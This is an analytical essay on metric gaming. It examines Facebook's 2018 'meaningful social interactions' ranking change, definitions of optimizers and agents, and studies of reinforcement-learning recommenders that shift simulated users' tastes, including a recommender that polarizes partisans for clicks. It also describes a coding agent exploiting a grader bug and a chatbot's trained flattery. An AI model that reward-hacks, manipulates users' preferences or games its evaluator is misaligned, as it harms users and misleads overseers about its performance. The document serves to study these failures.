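# Who is optimizing when a deployed AI system games its metric: the model, the firm or outside actors

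## Metrics, proxies and the Facebook ranking change of 2018

Companies use metrics to steer their large software systems. Their goals, such as satisfied users or well-informed readers, are usually hard to measure, so staff choose a proxy, something they can count that tends to rise and fall with the goal, such as clicks, minutes of viewing or survey scores. Metric gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

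AI systems add a difficulty because the system itself may be doing some of the gaming. When a deployed system scores well on its metric but fails at what the metric stood for, the cause may be the system, a firm that kept whichever version scored best, or outsiders who worked out what the system rewards. Several of these can act at once, and they look much alike from outside. Facebook's overhaul of its News Feed in January 2018 is a useful first case because leaked internal documents give a fairly close view of all three.

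The News Feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. The software behind it is a recommender, a system that selects and orders content for a user. It uses ranking signals, which are the features of content or behaviour that a recommender or search engine uses to order items, such as the number of long comments on a post or whether a video is live. Facebook has said it uses more than 10,000 signals, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation. Each time a user's feed refreshes, the software combines these signals into a single score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

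### Two reasons for the change

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less. They also wrote fewer posts of their own, continuing a years-long decline. In a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal memos that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Teams that studied the problem never fully explained it, but they came to suspect that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people's posts.

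In public, Facebook talked about well-being. Its post *Hard Questions* (2017) set out the research behind its position on whether time on social media is bad for people. One experiment it cited had students either read Facebook passively for ten minutes or post and talk with friends, and the passive readers reported worse moods (Fortune, 2017). In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the remedy in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher, leaving less room for publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement (commenting, sharing and the like) to go down, and the remaining time to be more valuable.

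Staff gave each other a second reason. In an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz described, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two reasons are compatible, since a feed that leaves people feeling better may well keep them coming back. But they conflict when a post draws many comments and leaves its readers worse off, and then it matters a good deal which reason takes priority.

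### What the points rewarded

The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff built the first version in little more than a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business story of October 2021 that drew on an internal note from December 2017. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to estimate how many additional posts people would write. So from the start the weights reflected both what users said they valued and what got them to post more.

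| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant having at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. A multiplier then adjusted for how close the two people were. It was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

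A holiday photo with 1,000 likes and no other interactions scores 1,000. A second post with 100 likes and 40 long comments scores 100 + (40 × 30) = 1,300, although at most 140 people responded to it. The score doesn't depend on what the comments say, so forty condolences add the same 1,200 points as forty insults. The multipliers reduce the weight of comments from strangers, and if every interaction on the second post is between strangers, its total drops to 390. But a long comment from a stranger still earns 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends at full value. Jenna Burrell of the research nonprofit Data & Society made a related criticism to Metz: as far as the note recorded, the company had not asked people in its surveys about the content of posts or comments.

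The points measured success after people had reacted. The ranker, the part of the recommender that orders posts, had to order them before anyone had reacted, so it used predictions. A simplified version multiplies the chance of each reaction by its points and adds up the results. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking post A and no chance of commenting on it, so A scores 0.30. She has a 5% chance of liking post B and a 1% chance of writing a long comment, so B scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 and is placed above A, even though she will most likely scroll past it. The real score had many more terms, including "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again.

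This arrangement could promote anger without an engineer writing a rule to favour it, because angry posts drew comments and reshares and the ranker correctly predicted that they would. Company researchers later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Facebook could counter this by cutting the score of a post that its software judged harmful. But in 2019, Merrill and Oremus reported, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred and a few posts reached as much as a billion, so halving one of those scores left the post at the top of the feed.

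### The managers' condition for a launch

A spokeswoman told Metz that before the release, Facebook tried the scale at various strengths in three tests on subsets of users. Such tests are usually A/B tests, in which users are randomly assigned different candidate versions of a product and staff compare the resulting metrics.

The change succeeded by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz reported that in tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as predicted, while the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz described an internal research note of November 2019 that recorded gains over 2018 in daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The findings on time may be compatible, since the feed is only part of the platform, but the difference matters because the company later offered the drop in time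 as proof of its good faith.

Managers' response when MSI and usage diverged suggests that MSI, a measure of meaningful interaction, was also serving as a proxy for keeping people on Facebook. In April 2018 staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer worked as a way to increase "sessions", roughly visits to the app, and that ranking public content was the better strategy. Facebook staff who planned a later ranking experiment for high-risk countries listed both MSI and sessions among their "core growth metrics".

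Users were not clearly better off. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Users did find material from close connections more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of the weight given to reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

Staff on the integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed fixes. In April 2019, one data scientist suggested that the company reduce the spread of posts from people the viewer neither knew nor followed. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts, after early tests in which less false content spread. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the removal. According to her April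 memo, he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This is a launch rule, a firm's criterion for releasing a variant to everyone. It was peculiar here because the proposed fix was meant to undo harm that the metric had caused, but had to pass a test based on the same metric. Any change that worked by reducing angry comments would tend to lower MSI, because angry comments counted towards it.

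The memo is one manager's record of one meeting, however, and other decisions, especially those on emoji reactions, fit a strict rule less well. In 2017 Facebook weighted all five new reactions, including "angry", at five times a like. It cut them to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and in September 2020 it set "angry" to zero. Staff had circulated similar proposals since July 2019, and at least once the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. When the weight finally went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active. If that finding is right, the old weight had not been increasing activity, and managers seeking engagement had no reason to keep it. A staff member later explained that the company had been cautious about treating different emotions differently. Public relations also played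 a part. Staff who wrote a July 2020 proposal said they had consulted the communications team on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Outsiders could see which of their posts did well, even without seeing the weights. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. The company's news videos and its pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

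In a memo that November titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. CNN (2021) quoted the finding from complaints made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked the documents. The correlation does not establish that negative comments led to more clicks, since a provocative article can attract both independently. Either explanation gives a publisher much the same reason to commission provocative articles.

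Political parties reported similar effects. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the ranking change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are examples of strategic adaptation, in which people change their content or behaviour to score better. In a cruder form of it, people posted comments consisting of "yes" or a single full stop to push items up the feed, because until a revision in 2020 each such comment counted as much as 15 likes.

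The Polish figure has become the best-known number in the affair, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests. The researchers did not name the party. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), described how the analytics firm Sotrender tried to check the parties' claims against their public posts. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, after it lost elections and well before the ranking change. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither change matches what the researchers heard. However, Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. It also found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. The evidence that Facebook rewarded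 negative posts after 2018 therefore looks stronger than the evidence that the parties responded by posting more of them.

The same report describes a case in which adaptation may have played little part. The far-right Confederation formed only in late 2018, after the change, and built the largest Facebook following of any Polish party. Its head of social media called the ranking a "hate algorithm" and said his party was good at emotional messages. A ranker can change the tone of a feed even if nobody changes how they write, by showing more posts from people who already write in the style it favours.

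### Facebook's reply and the limits of the record

Facebook disputed much of this. Its spokespeople argued that the change had the effect its name described, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," one told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). In an October 2021 note to staff (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*), Zuckerberg pointed out that the company had made the change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook, and that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and said this is why the company has an integrity team.

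Facebook's reply about polarization is reasonable, but its researchers had made a narrower charge in the memos. They wrote that the metric rewarded negative content and that some publishers and parties were responding to this incentive, which could be true even if Facebook did not cause the world's divisions. The argument from lost time is weaker. A company worried that its users might leave could sensibly accept a drop in the time they spent on its platform to keep them, so the drop is consistent with a commercial motive as well as a charitable one.

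Outside research has not settled the matter. *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (Engadget, 2022) reports on a comparison by Kevin Reuning and his co-authors of local US party pages on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. By the fall of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had jumped on Facebook but not on Twitter. Reuning said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta (formerly Facebook) called it implausible that the ranking change was responsible, saying that MSI reduced public content overall and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The Twitter comparison counts somewhat against the election explanation, because an election would presumably have energized party supporters on both sites, but it cannot rule out some other change at Facebook in the same months.

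Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Haugen's documents, mostly through journalists who chose what to quote. CBS News reported that Facebook called the leak a "curated selection". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published a batch of the files for Gizmodo in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but left out two parts of the company's own series explaining MSI because of sensitive content. Press accounts were also slanted. In *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Techdirt objected that the Washington Post's story on emoji weights read as though Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when it had given all the new reactions the same weight.

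Several witnesses had a stake in the outcome too. BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic and lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so its chief executive had reason to blame the ranking. Political parties that attack their opponents have good reason to blame an algorithm for it. The Journal disclosed that its owner, News Corp, had a commercial agreement to supply news through Facebook. The memos are still good evidence of what Facebook's staff measured and believed, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the anger the metric caused.

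Facebook has since moved a long way from the feed that MSI was supposed to protect. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time on content from friends, according to company data cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). It is still unclear who was optimizing in the 2018 episode. The ranker sorted posts by predicted interactions but could not write them. Managers picked the weights and made MSI a condition for later changes, yet kept at least one weight that seems to have brought them no benefit. Publishers and political parties wrote the posts with only a rough idea of the formula.

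Whether the ranking model, Facebook or outside actors did the optimizing affects what the case can teach about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own with little supervision. Blame, legal or otherwise, is a separate matter. If the ranker found by itself that promoting anger raised its metric, the episode is a small precedent for what such agents might do when they have a metric to raise. If the discovery came mostly from people at Facebook and at the newsrooms and political parties that depended on it, it is less clear how much the case shows about an agent working without those people.

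## What counts as an optimizer

To determine who was optimizing at Facebook, we first need a test for an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page, acknowledges that people who study the theory of agents still have no agreed formal definition. For metric gaming, it is enough to define an optimizer as a process or party that changes what happens so that a given quantity rises, and that would change it differently if the quantity were different.

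The last clause excludes actors who benefit only by luck. Poland's Confederation party wrote emotional posts that suited Facebook's 2018 ranking change, and it could have gained from the change without optimizing for it. A party was optimizing if it switched to attacks because they scored better, and would have switched to another kind of post if that had scored better.

Researchers have proposed several stricter tests, and these don't always pick out the same culprit.

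### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process compares many candidates and keeps the best. It can try one, score it and go back for another, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight. It uses sensor readings to correct its path as it flies, and each turn limits the turns it can make later.

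A/B tests look like selection, but they also resemble a borderline case that Demski calls control. A gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. The machines never change, so he can always go back to one he has tried, but Demski counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money. A firm that tests on live users is in a similar position, since the people who get the losing variant get a worse product.

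The distinction between selection and control affects what evidence survives. After selection, an investigator can compare the winner with the candidates that lost. For example, a firm that runs A/B tests has records of the variants it rejected. Control leaves only the path actually taken, so estimating its effect requires guessing what would have happened without it, such as what Polish parties would have posted if Facebook had left its ranking alone.

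A system can also combine selection and control. A chess program steers one game, but it picks each move by searching through many possible lines of play. Demski points out that such a search is only as good as the model it relies on. The same limit applies to a recommender that ranks posts by predicted score, because users may not react as predicted.

### Trained models and the processes that train them

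Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that improve a score, so the training process is an optimizer. Whether the finished model is also an optimizer depends on its internal structure, under the definition in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap holds water in well, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, because training lowered their error rate and they do no searching when they label a photograph.

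Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If it produces a model that runs its own search, they call that model a mesa-optimizer. The two can have different objectives. Suppose training rewards a model for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. The model may learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a model that learned to head for red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture. A model's training score therefore doesn't show what the model pursues, or whether it pursues anything.

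Optimization can also happen above training. Machine-learning researchers distinguish an inner loop, in which a model learns or acts, from an outer loop, which compares whole models and keeps those that score better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies an automated outer loop called population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A firm that tests product variants and launches the winner also runs an outer loop, with managers making the final choice.

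### The counterfactual test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Applying this definition doesn't require looking inside a model. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

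They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it sets off to the right, its chance of finding the cheese is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. With the original cheese placement, it would also go left if it learned that the ice had become so slippery that it would usually end up on the wrong side.

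If the experimenters instead hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse lands, a change in the ice no longer affects its choice, which shows that the mouse cared about position only as a way to get cheese. By the same reasoning, Facebook's managers seem to have valued meaningful social interactions partly as a way to get daily use, since they added video to the feed in places where more interactions did not bring more use. Their later reluctance to give up interactions for cleaner content fits this explanation less well, unless they still believed that interactions supported use in most places.

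The system must have a chance to learn of the change, which for a mouse takes many trials and for a person may take one email. Whether a system passes the test also depends on how much of its history one includes. A thermostat by itself fails, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because once the policy's weights are frozen it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do.

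Other definitions are narrower. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers only the machine in its current form, not how it came about. For metric gaming, the wider definition is usually more useful because a frozen model may be carrying out a strategy found during training.

### Present, revealed and pursued

People often infer a system's behaviour from its incentives. For example, they presume that a recommender makes its users more predictable because that would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues split this inference into steps. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs it.

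Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose firm scores it on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, driving the rest away would improve the score, which creates an incentive to do so. That incentive can stay hidden if the learning method ignores how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. An outer loop that compares recommenders after the audience has changed may reveal it, and in their experiments adding one sometimes did so without any change to the performance measure. Even then, the recommender may not pursue the incentive, because it may be too hard to predict which recommendations put people off, or another way of improving the score may work better.

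Behaviour is a poor guide to these steps. A recommender can drive moderate users away by accident, with no learned tendency to do so, and one that keeps its users may have had too little data to learn to drive them away.

### Five hard examples

On a hypothetical site, lurid titles draw clicks in the spring, but readers have tired of them by summer. The table applies the tests to five hypothetical parties that would all be promoting lurid titles in May.

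| | Selects among candidates | Steers by feedback | Drops lurid titles once they stop working | Gives up gains now for larger ones later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen click predictor, with a step that sorts by its scores | Yes, by predicted clicks | No | No | No |
| The same predictor, retrained nightly on its own logs | Yes | Yes, a day at a time | Yes, within days | No |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-run watch time, then frozen | Depends on its internals | Yes, within a visit | Generally no, unless training resumes | Yes, if training found that it paid |
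| Product team with a quarterly target | Yes, through A/B tests | Yes | Yes | Only within the quarter |
| Search marketer | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her clients will wait |

The tests give different results for the frozen predictor. Each time someone opens the site, the software scores hundreds of items and puts the highest first. Read literally, the definition in Hubinger and colleagues covers this, because the software searches through possible outputs for those that score high on an explicit objective. It is not an agent under the counterfactual test, because it will go on promoting lurid titles all summer even if readers stop clicking on them. The results are compatible, since the software maximizes *predicted* clicks and nothing in it responds when actual clicks differ from the prediction. An engineer could reprogram it to sort by something else, but that would be the engineer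 adapting rather than the software. However, if its inputs include each item's click rate over the past hour, lurid titles will move down the page as their click rates fall, even though the weights stay frozen.

Nightly retraining lets the system adapt as its users' tastes change, which is enough to pass the counterfactual test for clicks. This doesn't mean the system will choose videos for their effect on those tastes. Suppose a user has a 6% chance of clicking video A, which has no later effect. She has a 4% chance of clicking video B, but seeing B in her feed gives her a taste for the site that adds, on average, 0.05 clicks over the next month. Showing A yields 0.06 expected clicks and showing B yields 0.09. The predictor still ranks A first every night, because it is trained only to predict how likely each video is to get a click when shown. The extra clicks appear in later logs, but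 training credits them to the videos she clicked later. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to cultivate her taste is present but hidden.

The tests disagree here. Kenton and colleagues examined a recommender that one of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with other co-authors as a safe design. It would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so it would supposedly have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues objected that firms commonly build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to content, the user model would change, and so would the recommendations. They took this dependence as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. That conclusion seems too strong for the nightly predictor. Its rankings do depend on how exposure has changed people, and it can reinforce a taste that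 happens to be growing, but it would never give up clicks today to create that taste.

A recommender trained on long-run watch time could learn to cultivate users' tastes, because reinforcement learning can credit a recommendation with what the user watches over the following weeks. If the effect is small and the data noisy, though, the recommender may never act on that incentive. Once its weights are frozen, the model is harder to classify. Within a visit it may still steer the user quite skilfully, switching to short videos after the user abandons two long ones, so it is a controller in Demski's sense. But it fails the counterfactual test, as a thermostat does, because if it learned in training that cultivating some taste raises watch time, it will keep cultivating that taste after this stops being true. Nobody can tell from the steering alone whether the model plans ahead by internal search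 or follows learned habits.

The product team passes every test. Its target limits what it optimizes, because the target excludes losses that arrive after the quarter ends. People are also the clearest example of how an optimizer can recognize an incentive without pursuing it. A team may know that alarming notifications would raise daily use and still decide not to send them.

The predictor, the recommender and the team each work on one of the firm's metrics. The search marketer instead works to move her clients' pages up in search results, which may lower the search engine's own measures of quality. She can't see the ranking formula, but she can change a page and see how its ranking changes.

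### Is "optimizer" only a way of describing a system?

One objection is that this sorting depends on the observer's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. One must choose where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive only if any change of output counts as adapting. The frozen predictor and its hourly click rates raise the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, but others raise similar points. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, and Demski ends his essay wondering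 whether selection and control are kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose checking whether a system's rules for processing information change with its own activity. This test would distinguish the retrained predictor from the frozen one without referring to goals. But they offer it only as a necessary condition for agency, and it can't identify which quantity a system is raising, which an investigator of metric gaming needs to know.

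A better reply accepts that the observer chooses a frame. Once someone has chosen the boundary of the system, the quantity and the time allowed for adapting, whether the system changes its behavior is a fact that observers can get wrong. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reports simulations that give some support to this. The simulations varied which diseases a simulated doctor's patients had and recorded how the treatment policy shifted. Those shifts alone were enough to work out how the hidden causes were related, with high accuracy even when the doctor's choices were somewhat worse than the best available. This could hardly have worked if the doctor's adaptation existed only in the observer's interpretation.

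The objection does matter in practice, because no one can check the claim that "the algorithm optimized for anger" until the speaker says whether the algorithm includes nightly retraining, whether it includes the engineers who set the points, and how long it had to respond.

### Loops inside loops

The other objection starts from the fact that these systems are nested. Training runs inside a nightly schedule, which is part of a programme of A/B tests, which serves a firm's quarterly target. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that much practical optimization works this way, by searching for something that can itself search for a solution. An optimizer may create further optimizers deliberately or by accident. If the team built the recommender and the recommender found the angry posts, calling either one "the" optimizer can seem arbitrary.

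Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) goes further by not separating the optimizer from what it optimizes. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points, even when it is disturbed along the way. A tree is such a system, and Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree does the optimizing. If a platform is like a tree, it is also a mistake to ask which part of the platform does the optimizing.

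Flint contrasts the tree with a robot that moves a vase. If someone shifts the vase, the robot moves it back, but a small fault in the robot can stop the whole process. A platform is more like the robot and vase than the tree, because people can disable its parts separately. A firm can freeze a model's weights while A/B tests continue, or suspend launches while retraining continues. The loops also run at different speeds and use different information. Retraining responds overnight to clicks, while a newsroom responds over months to what it can see of its own traffic.

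Sometimes no single loop is responsible. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor-critic, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor only follows the critic's estimates, and the critic only adjusts them to be more accurate, but together they steer towards reward. An analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. Treating the two as one agent reveals the incentive. Likewise, a predictor that only forecasts clicks and a team that only launches winners may together push users towards content that neither would have pushed alone. Blocking either would then prevent the failure, so an investigator could fairly attribute all of the failure to each, and methods for measuring shares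 have to allow for this.

Several optimizers can therefore be at work on the same feed at the same time. Proving that one party was optimizing doesn't show that it caused a particular failure, or that the others didn't. A marketer may have been trying to rank higher all year while the failure came from a launch that would have gone ahead without her. The useful question is whose adaptation the failure depends on, which we can test by asking whether it would still have happened if one party had been unable to respond to the metric and the others had carried on as they were.

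## When the deployed model exploits its own metric

When a deployed system's score rises in a way that no manager, engineer or content creator chose, the model is the most likely optimizer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in training or evaluation in a way its designers did not intend. The term covers two cases. In the first, training reinforced a harmful strategy, and the deployed model repeats it. In the second, called run-time optimization, the deployed model finds a way to raise a score while it is running, with no change to its weights.

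A chatbot that flatters everyone because flattery once earned it good ratings has a trained habit. If users began to punish flattery, it would keep flattering them until somebody retrained it. A coding agent that reads the program that will grade it, finds a bug and exploits it is optimizing at run time, and might well look for another bug if somebody fixed that one.

### From the next click to long-run reward

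When recommenders game their metrics, they mostly do so through habits learned in training, and which habits they can learn depends on how training assigns credit. A next-click predictor learns from separate records, each containing what the system knew about a user, the video it showed her and whether she clicked, so a video gets no credit for what she watches afterwards.

Reinforcement learning works on sequences. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a version in production at YouTube, where it had to choose among millions of videos. It starts from a logged sequence of recommendations and the user's responses, such as clicks and watch time. A neural network condenses her history so far into a "state" and updates it after each event. For every recommendation in the sequence, the software then adds up the reward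 from that moment to the end, counting later rewards somewhat less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, is the discount factor. Training then makes the recommender more likely to show that video to users in a similar state, by an amount that grows with R_t.

Suppose a user watches the first video for 2 minutes, skips the second and watches the third for 30 minutes. With γ = 0.9, the first recommendation earns credit for 2 + 0 + (0.81 × 30) = 26.3 minutes. A system that predicts only immediate watch time would credit it with 2 minutes. The first video may have had nothing to do with the third, but over millions of sessions most such coincidences cancel out, and videos that do lead people to watch more later keep their extra credit. The credit is the same whether the video introduced the user to a subject she is glad to have found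 or made her too anxious to stop watching.

The learner had no real-time control over what people saw. It learned from logs of what a mixture of earlier recommenders had shown, and was updated many times before YouTube deployed a new version. Videos that the earlier recommenders rarely showed had few chances to earn reward in these logs. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by the new recommender's probability of showing the video divided by the earlier recommenders' probability of showing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this correction with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the log showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. The learner found the best item with the correction but favoured middling ones without it.

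The correction was incomplete in a way that affects what the system could learn about changing people. To keep the updates stable, Chen and colleagues corrected only for the current recommendation and ignored how later recommendations would differ between the old and new systems. Training therefore credited each recommendation with what users went on to watch under the old recommenders. A two-step plan, such as creating a taste now and serving it later, would be rewarded in training only if the old recommenders had happened to follow the first step with the second. They may often have done so, since a system that responds to clicks tends to serve a growing taste. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps, although its system also learns only from logs collected in advance.

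A recommender like YouTube's is frozen between deployments, so any new way to keep people watching has to come from training. The firm also contributed, because YouTube's staff tested the system live, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* each improved version became the control for the next.

### Simulated users with changeable tastes

A learning system that is rewarded for how much users watch later has an incentive to change them in ways that make them watch more. Two groups of researchers used simulated users to test whether such a system would act on this incentive.

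*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. The users gradually drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized engagement at the current step only (a "myopic" policy). Another used reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement, and a third did the same but was penalized for shifting users' tastes.

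Carroll and colleagues then scored the content users chose against three standards: their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Content scored by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
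| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic policy, but the content it served had about zero value by the users' original standards. It had moved most users to one region of the circle and served them content there. The myopic policy moved them in the same direction, but less. A recommender can shift tastes by accident, so the extra shift that appeared when the learner could count later rewards is better evidence of learning than the fact that tastes shifted at all.

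The penalty largely fixed the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement falls by nearly 30% in their figures, and a firm with an engagement target might consider that substantial. They also acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property.

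*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) made the manipulation easier to see with a simulated recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. By the rules of the simulation, partisans who see an article from the opposing side become more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75%.

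Thirty left-wing articles would earn an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from this user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push her to the ceiling, those eight would earn 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 could all be left-wing and would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The learner found a strategy of this kind using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated partisans not included in training the same way. The recommender had no way to polarize the centrist, who served as a kind of control, and it simply recommended what that user already liked.

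Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its users if it recommends something different from what the same learning process would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later tastes. This definition applies the earlier counterfactual test to the training process instead of the frozen model.

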